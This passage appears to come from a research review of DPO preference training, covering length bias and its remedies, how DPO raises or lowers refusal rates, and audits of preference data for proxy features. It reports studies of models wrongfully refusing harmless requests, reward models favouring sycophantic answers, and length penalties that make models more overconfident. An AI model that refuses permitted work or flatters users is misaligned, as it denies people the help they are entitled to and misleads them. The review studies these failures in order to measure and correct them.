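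Choosing α is difficult. Park and colleagues give 0.05 for the summaries in one part of their paper and 0.2 and 0.5 in another. Ferrara and colleagues found that a published value of 0.02 shrank answers to only 138 tokens on MultiPref, so they used 0.005. A single value of α also applies the same penalty per token to every prompt, whether the answer should be a date or an essay.

### Sampling or averaging the tokens

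SamPO changes how the log-ratios are summed instead of adding a penalty. If the chosen answer has 200 tokens and the rejected one has 100, it sums over a random 100 tokens of the chosen answer and all 100 of the rejected one. In the example above, both log-ratios become 5, so the chosen answer no longer has a lead.

Averaging is simpler. It divides each log-ratio by the length of its answer:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(\frac{\hat{r}(y_w)}{|y_w|} - \frac{\hat{r}(y_l)}{|y_l|}\right)\right]$$

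*Precision-Aware Learning Rate Transfer Across Block Count in LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes both the summed and the averaged loss, and uses the averaged one, with β set to 5, to train a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model. The large β makes up for the division in averaging. SimPO, a DPO variant from 2024, averages the log-probabilities themselves, drops the reference policy, and requires the chosen answer's average to lead by a set margin.

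According to *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), SimPO's averaging directly addresses the growth in length under DPO. Averaging removes the effect of summing more terms for longer answers, but it does not change the labels. Geng and colleagues used an averaged loss in all their DPO runs, including the one that produced 81 sections and the one in which GPT-4o's labels lengthened the answers. SamPO has the same limit, because raters who favour long answers still choose them more often. A length penalty acts directly on that preference, but does not separate the justified part from the rest.

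### How the remedies performed

Two studies measured the average number of tokens per answer under several of these methods. Lu and colleagues trained their models on UltraFeedback, and Ferrara and colleagues trained theirs on MultiPref.

| Training | Tülu 2 13B (Lu) | Llama 3 8B (Lu) | Qwen 2.5 0.5B (Ferrara) | Llama 3.1 8B (Ferrara) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 262 | 421 | 289 | 310 |
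| DPO | 372 | 422 | 385 | 378 |
| DPO with length penalty | 250 | 377 | 311 | 317 |
| SamPO | 339 | 375 | 421 | 383 |
| SimPO | 336 | 375 | Not tested | Not tested |

The penalty shortened answers in all four cases. SamPO shortened them in Lu and colleagues' experiments, but on MultiPref the smaller model's answers were longer with SamPO than with DPO, and the larger model's were about the same length with both. If summing over tokens had been the main cause of the growth on MultiPref, SamPO should have reduced it, so the raters' preference for longer answers is the more likely cause.

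Lu and colleagues found that ordinary DPO did not lengthen Llama 3's answers. They attribute this to the model's earlier training, which had already included RLHF and DPO.

SamPO scored highest for quality on AlpacaEval 2 after adjustment for length. With Tülu 2, it scored 17.6, against 15.0 for DPO, 13.4 for the penalty and 7.8 for SimPO. With Llama 3, it scored 32.0, against 23.2 for DPO, 27.4 for the penalty and 31.3 for SimPO. SimPO's poor result with Tülu 2 may be partly due to its settings, because Lu and colleagues kept almost all of these the same across methods.

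They also trained the Pythia model on the two datasets that Park and colleagues had used. GPT-4 compared 256 answers from each trained model with the SFT model's.

| Training | Dialogue win rate | Dialogue tokens | Summary win rate | Summary tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 74.5% | 250 | 61.0% | 54 |
| DPO with an SFT term | 86.1% | 41 | 45.7% | 41 |
| SamPO | 82.8% | 113 | 65.7% | 70 |
| SimPO | 78.9% | 15 | 33.3% | 32 |

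SamPO more than halved the length of the dialogue answers but made the summaries longer than DPO's. SimPO made its answers too short. For example, it answered one prompt with only "Sure!", where the dataset's preferred answer offered to send some links. GPT-4 still preferred SimPO's very short dialogue answers to the SFT model's 79% of the time, so a high win rate does not guarantee that a length correction has left enough content. The length penalty appeared to have little effect on the dialogue answers, which averaged 246 tokens. But the paper gives the same length, to two decimal places, for another method, so one of the two figures may be a copying error.

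Lu and colleagues also tested SamPO on a much larger model, with 72 billion parameters. Annotators marked its answers as acceptable or incorrect on reading comprehension, logical reasoning and role-play. On average, 70.0% were acceptable after SFT, 72.0% after DPO and 78.2% after SamPO. The largest gain over DPO was in logical reasoning, from 73.3% to 83.6%. These results are the best sign that SamPO's benefit extends beyond small models, though Lu and colleagues do not report answer lengths for this test.

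Length penalties were also less effective when developers repeated DPO over several rounds. *Debiasing Online Preference Learning via Preference Feature Preservation* (2025) tested a penalty on the reward and the penalty from Park and colleagues in this setting, and both had only a limited effect on length. Each round creates new pairs from the latest model, so any remaining preference for length can build up further. The study's own method, which keeps the mix of preferred features stable across rounds, shortened answers more.

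### What happens to other features

On MultiPref, raters favoured formatted answers about as strongly as long ones. When only one answer used Markdown (simple codes for headings, lists and bold text), they chose it about 73% of the time. But DPO raised the smaller Qwen model's use of Markdown only from 58% to 62% of answers, which is within the variation between runs, and hardly changed the Llama model's. Part of the reason may be that only 26% of judgements involved pairs where just one answer used Markdown, while 59% involved large differences in length.

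Ferrara and colleagues measured how often the implicit reward agreed with the raters on held-out pairs. Agreement was 6.6 percentage points higher when only one answer had Markdown than on other pairs, which suggests that the model had learned to use formatting as a cue. For length, the gap was 12.6 points with the smaller model and 9.5 with the larger.

The length penalty turned the gap for length negative, to about −4 points in both models. Ferrara and colleagues conclude that the penalty made the models prefer shorter answers. But the models may instead have ignored length, which would also make them do worse on pairs whose labels depend on it.

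Their own method adds a number to the chosen answer's lead when that answer is longer and subtracts the number when it is shorter. Training fits this number to the data, whereas a developer has to set α by hand. The method removed about half the length DPO had added and brought the gap close to zero in the smaller model. But a developer has to name each feature in advance, and the method doesn't correct for any that are left out.

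Correcting one feature can also strengthen another. When the stronger penalty cut answers to 138 tokens, the share with Markdown rose to 70%, above the level after ordinary DPO. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, call this bias substitution. Their main example uses GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that trains a model on its own scored answers, rather than DPO. With a penalty on length, a 3-billion-parameter Llama model wrote shorter answers, but it also expressed more confidence and answered fewer open-ended factual questions correctly, while its accuracy on multiple-choice questions stayed the same. Without the penalty, neither its confidence nor accuracy changed, so the penalty caused both shifts.

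Developers can also use DPO's sensitivity to formatting on purpose. *Every FLOP Counts* (2025), on the Ling family of models, describes an extra DPO phase to fix poorly structured answers. The two answers in each pair had identical reasoning and differed only in formatting. The bold-heading experiment had a similar design, but here the developers wanted the model to learn the difference.

### When a longer answer is a better one

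A longer answer can win because it contains more of what the user needs. "About ten minutes" is enough for the egg question, but someone who asks why yolks turn green needs an explanation. Looking through their best pairs, Geng and colleagues found that the larger model gave more detail on some factual questions and, on some others, worked through the reasoning where the smaller model gave only an answer. Penalising length would weaken what the model could learn from such pairs. Longer answers also won more often in the blind trial with Islamic scholars, but the judges had been told to value completeness.

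Ettinger and colleagues faced this trade-off with Olmo 3, where the chosen answer was longer in many pairs. Controlling length during DPO made the model much more concise but lowered its benchmark scores. After the later reinforcement learning stage, however, the model with length control scored higher, and its training had progressed more reliably.

Preference labels alone cannot show how much of raters' preference for longer answers is justified. Ferrara and colleagues prove this for a model in which a rater's choice depends on an answer's quality plus a personal bias towards some feature. Suppose longer answers win 73% of the time, or by about 1 in log-odds. The longer answers could be better by 1 and the raters unbiased, or the answers could be equally good and every rater biased towards length by 1. Both cases predict the same labels, so collecting more would not distinguish them. Comparing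 raters shows who favours length more than others do, but not whether the group as a whole favours it too much.

Evidence from outside the labels can separate the two explanations, for example from tests that change length while holding content constant. *One Bias After Another* (2026) did this for reward models, using a language model to rewrite correct maths solutions at two to three times the length with the same answer. It then measured how often each reward model preferred a correct solution to an incorrect one. A reward model based on DeBERTa, a small language model, preferred the correct solution 49.5% of the time when it was concise and 83.7% when it was verbose. For Skywork-Qwen, an 8-billion-parameter model, the rate fell from 84.9% for concise solutions to 71.0% for verbose ones. The direction of a length bias therefore has to be measured for each judge.

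The same test would work with human raters. If they prefer a padded answer to the original, they are rewarding length itself. A second test could remove repetition from long chosen answers while keeping the information. If raters still prefer the shortened answers, they are responding to the content.

After training, a developer can check which answers got longer. An answer to the egg question should stay about the same length, so growth there is probably padding. Longer answers to questions that need an explanation could be an improvement, and experts can check whether the added points are correct and relevant.

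Lamparth and colleagues recommend judging a length correction by examining fresh answers from the corrected model, and measuring confidence and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) as well as length and correctness. They prove that scores on a fixed set of answers cannot distinguish a successful correction from one that shifts the bias elsewhere or does harm. None of the 30 published methods they surveyed came with the evidence needed to distinguish these outcomes. For DPO, the most direct test would be to train two models on the same pairs, one with the correction and one without, and compare their accuracy on questions with known answers. If the shorter answers are just as accurate and cover the same points, the correction removed padding.

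## How refusal rates shift

DPO can make a model refuse more often or less often, depending on what the preference pairs contain:

| Prompt | Chosen answer | Rejected answer | Likely effect on refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Refusal | Harmful answer | More refusals, sometimes of harmless requests too |
| Harmless | Helpful answer | Refusal | Fewer refusals, sometimes of harmful requests too |
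| Harmful | Refusal | Another refusal | Can be fewer, because refusals resemble one another |
| Harmless | Helpful answer | Less helpful answer | Can be fewer, although neither answer is a refusal |

Chosen-only SFT makes refusals more likely whenever the chosen answer is a refusal. If the rejected answer is also a refusal, DPO can instead make refusals less likely.

### Why one refusal rate is not enough

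A wrongful refusal is a refusal of a harmless request, such as declining to explain how to kill a frozen process. A safety test needs to measure refusal rates on both harmful and harmless prompts, because a model that refused everything would have a perfect rate on the harmful ones and be useless. In *Arabic Safety Alignment as Selective Refusal*, Zbib, Bazzi and Mohanna (2026) used supervised fine-tuning on refusals alone, and their models came close to refusing everything. Three of the five refused over 80% of harmless prompts within 10 training steps, and the other two within 30.

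A high refusal rate on harmful prompts does not show that a model bases its refusals on risk. *RefusalBench* (2026) found that GPT-5.5 refused 57.9% of harmless biology prompts but 51.9% of borderline ones.

A response can fail to refuse without being harmful. In a human audit, Zbib and colleagues examined 44 responses to harmful prompts that were not effective refusals. Of these, 25 were harmful, nine mixed a refusal with some of the requested content, six were confused or irrelevant, and four steered the user towards something safe.

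### Training to refuse that reduced refusals

Razin and colleagues used DPO to train two models, Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, to refuse unsafe requests more often, but both ended up refusing less often. Both models had already had some safety training. The researchers took the prompts from SORRY-Bench, a collection of unsafe requests, and used about 370 of them for training.

Each model wrote two answers to every prompt, and a judge model marked each answer as a refusal or not. If only one was a refusal, the refusal became the chosen answer. If both were refusals, or neither was, a general-purpose reward model picked the better one. The researchers then trained each model on its own pairs for one pass, with β set to 0.1.

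| Refusal rate on the training prompts | Before DPO | After DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B-IT | 80.5% | 54.8% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 74.4% | 33.4% |

Refusal rates fell similarly on the held-out prompts. For over 70% of prompts, both answers in the pair were refusals. Lowering the probability of one refusal also lowered the other's (likelihood displacement), and some of the lost probability went to harmful answers. For example, Llama had twice refused to write an email recruiting retired women into a pyramid scheme, but after DPO it wrote the email.

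DPO often involves some trade-off between safety and helpfulness, but here no pair rewarded helping with a request over refusing it. Razin and colleagues chose the highest learning rate that kept training stable, about eight times the one in the DPO-Shift experiments, so a lower rate might have preserved more refusals.

### Filtering out similar pairs

The researchers looked for the pairs responsible using their CHES score, which is high when the model's hidden states for the two answers are similar. They used a version normalised for length because almost all products of hidden states are positive, so a long rejected answer raises the ordinary score whatever it contains.

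Pairs with two refusals or two non-refusals generally scored higher than pairs with one of each. Training on either kind of same-type pair alone also lowered refusal rates. Razin and colleagues then kept only the 5% of pairs with the lowest scores, which is fewer than 20 pairs per model, and compared this with other remedies:

| Training | Change in chosen log-probability, Gemma | Change in chosen log-probability, Llama | Refusal rate |
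|---|---|---|---|
| DPO on all pairs | −59.2 | −48.1 | Fell sharply |
| DPO with an SFT term | +20.2 | +28.6 | Did not fall |
| DPO on the filtered pairs | −45.7 | −27.7 | Rose more than with the SFT term |
| DPO on human-labelled pairs | +54.6 | +24.9 | Did not fall |

The comparison was fair to the SFT term, because the researchers set its strength to give the highest refusal rate on the training prompts. The term kept the chosen answers probable, but filtering raised refusals more, even though the chosen answers still lost probability with filtering. Much of that probability must have gone to other refusals, so this shift was mostly benign.

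Training on so few pairs also means fewer updates, which could explain a smaller fall in refusals but not a rise. Keeping up to 15% of the pairs gave similar results, while keeping more than that lowered refusal rates again. A developer who can classify refusals could probably get much of the same benefit more simply by keeping only pairs in which one answer refuses and the other complies.

The human-labelled pairs were of this kind, with a refusal always preferred to a non-refusal. Their success supports the view that the two answers need to differ clearly, although the runs on those pairs used one-fifth the learning rate for both models.

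### Later evidence on lost refusals

Later work supports choosing safety pairs carefully. *When Do Model Internals Help?* (2026) found that DPO on 5,406 filtered pairs with contrasting answers worked better for Llama-3.1-8B than DPO on the larger original dataset. With a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, attacks designed to suppress refusals succeeded 24.0% of the time after training on 1,000 high-quality pairs and 25.0% after training on 5,000 unfiltered ones. Each figure comes from a single run, so the two results are best treated as a tie, although the high-quality set had only a fifth as many pairs.

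The same CHES filter can lower win rates on general data. When *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* applied it to UltraFeedback, the length-adjusted win rate was 8.13% with 90% of the pairs kept and 6.16% with half kept. Similar answers to a general question can still differ in useful ways. Displacement also tends to do less damage on general data than in safety training, where the alternative to a refusal may be a harmful answer.

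Training on a refusal to one prompt may also affect refusals to other prompts, since they often share the same wording. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) found that training on one pair changed the probabilities of related answers in other pairs, and suggested that this may cause displacement. Lowering the probability of "I can't help with that" for one request could therefore make the model less likely to refuse others.

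Refusals can fall even when the preference data is about general helpfulness. In *Similar Models Learn Differently*, Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026) trained a 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model with SFT on instructions that included some refusals, then with DPO on 60,000 UltraFeedback pairs. Over three runs, refusals of harmful prompts fell by an average of 32.2 percentage points. The fall was 11.7 points on AdvBench, a set of plainly harmful requests, and 51.9 on the unsafe prompts in XSTest, which also contains safe prompts that sound dangerous.

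Rejected answers cannot fully explain the drop in refusals, because reinforcement learning on finding greatest common divisors also lowered the refusal rate by 16.9 points. Further training of any kind may weaken a behaviour it does not reward. In another version of the model, trained on safety-related text just before SFT, the refusal rate fell by only 24.0 points during DPO. But that version also refused harmless prompts more often, and a separate classifier showed at most a weak difference in how harmful the two models' outputs were.

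DPO can also fail to teach a model to refuse. *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (2026) describes three unsuccessful attempts to do so with a 1-billion-parameter model for Brazilian Portuguese. In one, the training metrics were almost perfect, yet the model refused none of 16 held-out harmful prompts. Those metrics compare the probabilities of two fixed answers, but whether the model refuses in use depends on how it begins its own answer.

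### When refusals are usually the chosen answers

Refusals of different requests often begin with the same few words, such as "I'm sorry, but I can't". If refusals appear only on the chosen side of the pairs, DPO can lower its loss by making this opening more likely after any prompt. The model then learns the wording of a refusal without learning which requests to refuse. Pairs that prefer help to refusal on harmless prompts counteract this, because the model has to use the request to distinguish the better answer.

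Zbib and colleagues tried two designs, each with 10,000 harmful and 10,000 harmless prompts. For the harmful prompts, both designs paired a preferred refusal with a rejected harmful answer. For the harmless prompts, one design paired two helpful answers, so a refusal was never the rejected answer. Two Llama runs with this design refused 29.5% and 74.8% of harmless test prompts, both more than the 22.0% after SFT. The large gap between the two runs shows how unstable the training was.

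The other design preferred a helpful answer to a refusal on harmless prompts. Its results for the four models with direct measurements were:

| Model | Harmless prompts refused, after SFT | Harmless prompts refused, after DPO | Harmful prompts refused, after SFT | Harmful prompts refused, after DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALLaM 7B | 16.5% | 16.3% | 92.3% | 88.1% |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 22.6% | 17.9% | 92.8% | 86.1% |
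| Qwen 2.5 7B | 18.6% | 13.7% | 92.4% | 89.5% |
| Llama 3 8B | 22.0% | 31.3% | 92.8% | 96.2% |

With DPO, three models refused fewer prompts of both kinds, while Llama refused more of both. The gap between the two refusal rates, a rough measure of how well a model distinguishes the two kinds, widened only for the larger Qwen model. DPO mostly changed these models' overall tendency to refuse, and whether refusals rose or fell depended on the model as well as the pairs.

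The way developers select pairs can make wrongful refusals worse. In *Towards Safety Reasoning in LLMs* (2025), DPO on pairs from standard sampling-based selection raised the share of safe responses to 100%, but accuracy on a test of wrongful refusal fell as low as 51.82%. The paper's own method of building pairs gave a better balance between the two.

### Safety pairs from several models

If one model writes the refusals and another writes the rejected answers, the refusals and rejected answers also differ in style. In *More is Less*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested how much the source of the answers matters. They ran SFT on general and safety data for six models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, then DPO on pairs for 10,000 safety prompts. In some datasets, answers were labelled chosen or rejected by their source alone, while in others a reward model or human raters made the choice.

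They tested each model on 100 AdvBench requests. The table gives averages over the six models, calculated from their results. An answer counts as harmful if GPT-4o gave it the worst of five scores.

| Source of the pairs | Harmful answers | Answers with a refusal phrase |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset's chosen answers over the model's own | 57% | 14% |
| Larger models' answers over the model's own | 55% | 15% |
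| GPT-4o's answers over the model's own | 54% | 23% |
| Best over worst from six similar-sized models | 28% | 37% |
| Original human-labelled pairs | 26% | 26% |
| Best over worst from all eleven models | 22% | 64% |
| Best over worst of the model's own answers | 14% | 46% |

The source of the answers made little difference when the researchers built pairs in the same ways from general prompts and tested the models on general benchmarks. With the safety prompts, training on the model's own ranked answers gave the fewest harmful answers for all six models, though by only two points for each of the two Mistral models. Training on pairs from all eleven models led to more refusal phrases but also more harmful answers, as would be expected if some models had learned the wording of refusals better than the reasons for them.

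Wang and colleagues attribute the failures to surface cues. A simple classifier could separate GPT-4o's chosen answers from the model's own almost perfectly, and the DPO loss on these pairs fell close to zero within a few steps. But they could not identify the cue. In a test where 51% of answers were harmful, the harmful share was 49% after they matched the lengths of the two answers in each pair, 60% after they removed formatting artefacts, and 53% after they matched relevance to the prompt.

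The way answers were labelled may also explain the shift. The first and fifth rows of the table use the same prompts and chosen answers, yet replacing the original rejected answers with the model's own more than doubled the rate of harmful answers. Because the models had already had safety training, some of their own answers were probably sound refusals, which DPO then made less likely. This would resemble the refusal pairs in Razin and colleagues' experiment. Most of the damage may therefore come from labelling answers by source without judging their quality. When a reward model chose between answers, using all eleven models instead of one raised the harmful share by only 8 points.

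The tests did not check for wrongful refusals, so the safest models may also have refused too much. Some developers have nevertheless moved towards refusals written by the model itself. *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) compared human-written refusals with ones that its SFT model wrote when prompted to refuse, and adopted the model's own as the chosen answers.

### Wrongful refusals after SFT and after DPO

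No study appears to have trained chosen-only SFT and DPO separately from the same checkpoint on the same safety pairs and then measured wrongful refusals. The closest is *Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages* (2026), in which Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues translated safety pairs into Hausa, a West African language. They ran SFT on the chosen answers with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model, then ran DPO on the resulting model with the same pairs. One version used 3,000 pairs that people had corrected, and the other added 7,000 uncorrected machine translations.

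| Training | Harmless prompts refused | Helpfulness on harmless prompts | Language quality on harmful prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.6% | 0.256 | 0.021 |
| SFT, 3,000 answers | 40.5% | 0.180 | 0.238 |
| SFT then DPO, 3,000 pairs | 11.0% | 0.255 | 0.023 |
| SFT, 10,000 answers | 24.5% | 0.260 | 0.350 |
| SFT then DPO, 10,000 pairs | 11.0% | 0.235 | 0.036 |

The last two columns are scores from 0 to 1, and Gemini was the judge throughout. DPO greatly reduced wrongful refusals, which Lemofouet and colleagues take as evidence that it taught the model when to refuse. But the DPO models score close to the untrained model on every measure, including Hausa, where both do very poorly, so DPO may simply have undone most of what SFT had changed.

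Every version of the model, including the untrained one, was scored as refusing all 500 harmful prompts. The untrained model often failed to engage with the prompt, and the judge counted that as safe. The test therefore could not show whether DPO made the model safer. The researchers describe each machine-translated pair as two safe answers of different quality. Adding these pairs left the rate of wrongful refusals after DPO unchanged at 11.0%.

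Results from a much larger model also suggest that preference training can reduce wrongful refusals. *Command A* (2025) reports that, at both 8 and 111 billion parameters, SFT was more efficient at making models safer, while preference training was crucial for limiting excessive refusals. The recipe used SFT on safety data and preference pairs for helpfulness, so it does not compare the two methods on the same answers. The team used IPO, a close relative of DPO, after finding that the two performed similarly.

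### Two standards behind one label

People can agree that an answer is a refusal and still disagree about whether it is the better answer. In Zbib and colleagues' audit, two annotators agreed on 89.0% of responses when deciding only whether each was a refusal, with a κ of 0.78. To choose the better answer, raters must also decide what the user should get. If someone asks how much paracetamol is dangerous, a rater thinking of self-harm may prefer a refusal that points to a helpline, while one thinking of a worried parent may prefer an answer that gives the limit.

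A preference label records only which answer the rater chose. Suppose 55% of raters apply a safety standard to a prompt and choose the refusal, while 45% choose the informative answer. With β at 0.1, DPO's optimum multiplies the odds of refusing by about 7, so a model that began by refusing half the time would refuse 88% of the time. Training normally stops well short of that, but a nearly even split over standards still pushes the model towards refusal.

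A single dataset can also mix the two standards without any disagreement between raters. In Razin and colleagues' pairs, "chosen" meant the safer answer when only one of the two was a refusal, but when both were refusals it meant the one the reward model scored higher. Breaking those ties at random gave similar results, so the fall in refusals did not depend on the reward model's scores. With separate labels for whether a request warrants refusal and which answer is better written, a developer could keep pairs ranked only on writing out of safety training.

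## Checking preference data and trained models for proxy features

A proxy feature is a measurable property, such as length, that correlates with being chosen but is not the quality that raters set out to judge. The search for proxy features starts with the preference pairs because a developer can easily audit them before any training.

### Predicting the chosen answer without reading it

The basic audit applies a rule that ignores content, such as "pick the longer answer", and counts how often the rule picks the chosen answer. For a feature that an answer either has or lacks, such as a list or a refusal, only pairs in which exactly one answer has it are informative. If the feature were unrelated to the labels, the rule would be right about 50% of the time. With 10,000 informative pairs, the standard error is half a percentage point, so even 52% would probably reflect a real link between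 the feature and the labels.

In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) examined 2,500 pairs from the Skywork collection, which several leading reward models were built on. When only one answer in a pair used list-style formatting, that answer was chosen 65.5% of the time. For technical jargon, the figure was 54.4%.

The audit should also cover which model wrote each answer. *Style over Substance* (2026) examined preferences between descriptions of emotions from seven systems. A predictor given only the lengths scored 56.1 out of 100, while one given only the source of each description scored 65.5. On pairs of similar length, a rule that ignored content scored 64.4, and judge models given the descriptions scored 64.9 to 65.6. A simple text classifier could identify the source 99.5% of the time, so a model trained on such labels could learn to favour one system's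 style.

### Why a small average gap can mislead

In *Preference learning in shades of gray*, Oprea and Bâra (2026) audited Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. Chosen answers averaged about 956 characters and rejected ones 940, and about 72 to 73% of each group contained a refusal. They concluded that neither feature alone is very informative about preference. They also trained reward models and measured AUC, the probability that a model scores a random chosen answer above a random rejected one (0.5 is chance). Their best model reached 0.74 from the text alone, 0.76 with a refusal flag added, 0.77 with length, and 0.84 with length, refusal, toxicity and similarity to the prompt together.

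Oprea and Bâra's averages probably understate the relative difference in length. Park and colleagues reported 79.6 and 75.7 tokens for the same dataset. At about four characters per token, that is also a gap of 16 characters, but on answers of only about 320. Oprea and Bâra's sample rows show whole conversations, so their averages seem to include earlier turns that both answers share, which would make a gap of 5% look like one of under 2%. Shared turns could also explain the implausibly high refusal rate, since a refusal phrase in an earlier turn would count for both answers.

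Even a correct average can hide strong effects that point in opposite directions, as in this invented dataset:

| Prompts | Share of pairs | Average length lead of the chosen answer | "Pick the longer answer" is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for an explanation | 50% | +200 characters | 90% |
| Ask for a single fact | 50% | −168 characters | 20% |
| All | 100% | +16 characters | 55% |

Length predicts preference only weakly overall but strongly within each kind of prompt. That may be harmless, since explanations often should be longer than factual answers, but a developer who looked only at the bottom row would not know to check whether it is.

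### Finding features that nobody listed

An audit of this kind covers only the features a developer thinks of. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's in My Human Feedback?*, automated the search for features. They represented each answer as a vector and trained a sparse autoencoder, a small network that breaks the difference between two answers' vectors into a few recurring features. They then had a language model describe each feature in words, and used a regression to estimate how much each feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred, with the difference in word count held constant.

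They applied the method to seven datasets, after removing prompts with objectively correct answers. In votes from Chatbot Arena, Markdown formatting raised an answer's chance of winning by 19 percentage points and refusing lowered it by 31. In Anthropic's data, going along with violent or illegal requests lowered an answer's chance of winning by 14 points, and so did deflecting or expressing uncertainty instead of replying directly. Raters therefore favoured refusal on some prompts and penalised something close to it on others, which can leave the overall refusal rate unchanged. Mixing the two datasets would also give a model conflicting training signals about refusals.

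These effects are correlations, so a feature may just accompany what raters cared about. One way to check is to compare answers that share the suspect feature. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (2026) tested this on deliberately planted artefacts. A criterion that actually tracked a planted token had an AUC of 0.70 across the whole dataset but 0.50 within groups of answers that were alike on that token. The AUCs of two genuine quality criteria stayed at about 0.6. Statistical tests flagged only 6 of 68 known nuisance criteria, so someone still has to judge what each criterion measures.

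### Changing one feature at a time

Rewriting answers gives stronger evidence than comparing existing ones. For each of five features, Bharadwaj and colleagues built 100 pairs of answers that differed mainly in that feature. A language model rewrote an answer to add the feature, then rewrote the result to remove it, so both versions in a pair carried traces of rewriting. Three people judged each pair, and the researchers compared the majority choice with the choices of four reward models and three general-purpose language models.

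The models' choices conflicted with the human majority in 39.4% of cases on average. Even a perfect model would sometimes conflict with it, because a majority of three people is noisy. The direction of the errors is more informative than their rate. Across the five features, having more of a feature correlated with winning at an average of +0.36 for a strong reward model and −0.12 for people.

The features differed a great deal:

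- **Structure:** models preferred the structured version 89.5% of the time, but people liked it nearly as much, so reward models conflicted with them in only about 15% of cases.
- **Jargon and vagueness:** reward models conflicted with people in more than half of cases, although the training data had leaned towards jargon only slightly.
- **Sycophancy:** the general-purpose models preferred the flattering version about 75 to 85% of the time, and people about 50%.

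A developer can run the same test on a DPO-trained model by computing the implicit reward of both versions of an answer. If one version is padded, it also helps to check the average reward per token, because the total depends on the number of tokens.

Ferrao, van der Lende and colleagues (2025), in *The Anatomy of Alignment*, looked for proxy features inside the model. They froze two Gemma 2 models and used SimPO on UltraFeedback to train a small add-on that strengthens or weakens interpretable features. In the 2-billion-parameter model, the add-on lowered the loss from 6.99 to 2.58. Switching off its adjustments to style features raised the loss to 5.12, while switching off those related to honesty, safety and ethics raised it only to 2.63. The 9-billion-parameter model showed a smaller difference in the same direction. An add-on at one layer may not learn what full DPO training would, but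 the result shows how far style alone can reduce a preference loss.

### Designing the training runs

In a fair comparison, DPO and chosen-only SFT start from the same checkpoint and use the same prompts and chosen answers. Each method needs its own learning rate and stopping point, because settings that suit one can work badly for the other. The developer should run the same number of trials for each method, choose settings on one set of prompts, and report results on another. If a judge that favours long answers picks the settings, the tuning will favour longer answers too.

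Several random seeds per method show how much results vary by chance. Variation can be large, as Zbib and colleagues' two Llama runs with the same design showed. Further runs help to explain any gap:

| Training run | Question it helps to answer |
|---|---|
| DPO on reversed pairs | Does the gain depend on which answer is marked as chosen? |
| DPO on pairs matched for length | Does the gain survive when length cannot predict the label? |
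| DPO on a random subset of the same size | How much does training on fewer pairs cost? |
| DPO on the matched pairs, reversed | Do the labels still matter once length is out of the way? |

The last run is useful because reversing ordinary pairs also reverses any preference for length, so a worse result shows that the labels matter, but not that they reflect quality.

To match pairs for length, a developer can keep only those whose answers differ in length by less than, say, 10%. A method that keeps more data is to drop pairs until the longer answer is preferred half the time within each kind of prompt. Neither method removes other differences in style.

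Preference data should be audited again after any selection of pairs. In *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (2026), raters had chosen the shorter answer in 40.3% of a large pool of human-labelled pairs. The share was 80.6% in the tenth that TracIn, a method for estimating each training example's influence, selected as most valuable, compared with 39.9% in a random tenth. A developer using the TracIn selection would have trained on data that strongly favoured short answers, even though the full pool favoured long ones.

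The trained models also need to be checked, because an audit of the data cannot show how much training will change a model's answers. The raters in MultiPref favoured length and formatting about equally, yet Ferrara and colleagues found that DPO made answers much longer and hardly changed their use of Markdown.

### Estimating the win rate at equal length

A length-controlled win rate estimates how often a model would win if its answers were as long as its opponent's. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, fit a regression to a judge's verdicts:

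$$P(\text{win}) = \sigma\left(m + \phi \tanh\left(\frac{\Delta}{s}\right) + d\right)$$

Here m is the model's general advantage over its opponent, Δ is how much longer its answer is, and s is the standard deviation of these length differences across prompts. The coefficient φ measures how strongly winning is associated with length, and d adjusts for the prompt's difficulty. Because the tanh function flattens out, each extra word matters less than the last. Setting Δ to zero and averaging over the prompts gives the length-controlled rate.

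Suppose m is 0.2, φ is 0.6 and d is 0. On a prompt where the model's answer is one standard deviation longer, the length term is 0.6 × 0.76, or 0.46. The predicted chance of winning is σ(0.66), or 66%. Without the length term, it is σ(0.2), or 55%, so about two thirds of the model's 16-point lead over 50% is associated with length.

Dubois and colleagues tested the method by asking GPT-4 for concise or detailed answers and comparing them with its ordinary ones. The raw win rate ranged from 22.9% to 64.3%, while the length-controlled rate ranged only from 41.9% to 51.6%. Controlling for length also raised the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena from 0.94 to 0.98, but this gain was not statistically significant (p = 0.07).

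The method can still mislead. When Dubois and colleagues cut most of a model's answers to a few characters, its raw win rate was 3.7% but its controlled rate was 25.9%, because the regression attributed the losses to length. Limiting the size of φ reduced the controlled rate to 12.2%. In *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024), one 8-billion-parameter model's controlled rate varied between 23% and 29% when it was told to write longer or shorter answers. The estimate is also weak when one model's answers are longer on nearly every prompt, because few comparisons then involve answers of equal length.

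A harder problem arises when the extra length is useful. Hu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, gave GPT-4 different instructions and compared the results with its ordinary answers:

| Instruction | Win rate, human raters | Win rate, model judge | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Be concise | 10.8% | 16.0% | 35.2% |
| Be detailed | 61.6% | 65.8% | 54.1% |
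| Be detailed, relevant and logical | 66.7% | 70.2% | 49.4% |

Hu and colleagues treat the gap between the first and last columns as a fault in length control. That seems too strong, because the human win rates reflect people's views on length, which the controlled rate deliberately excludes. But the controlled rate may miss a real improvement. In the last row it suggests none, although people preferred these answers two times out of three. Only a check of the content can show whether they were right to prefer them.

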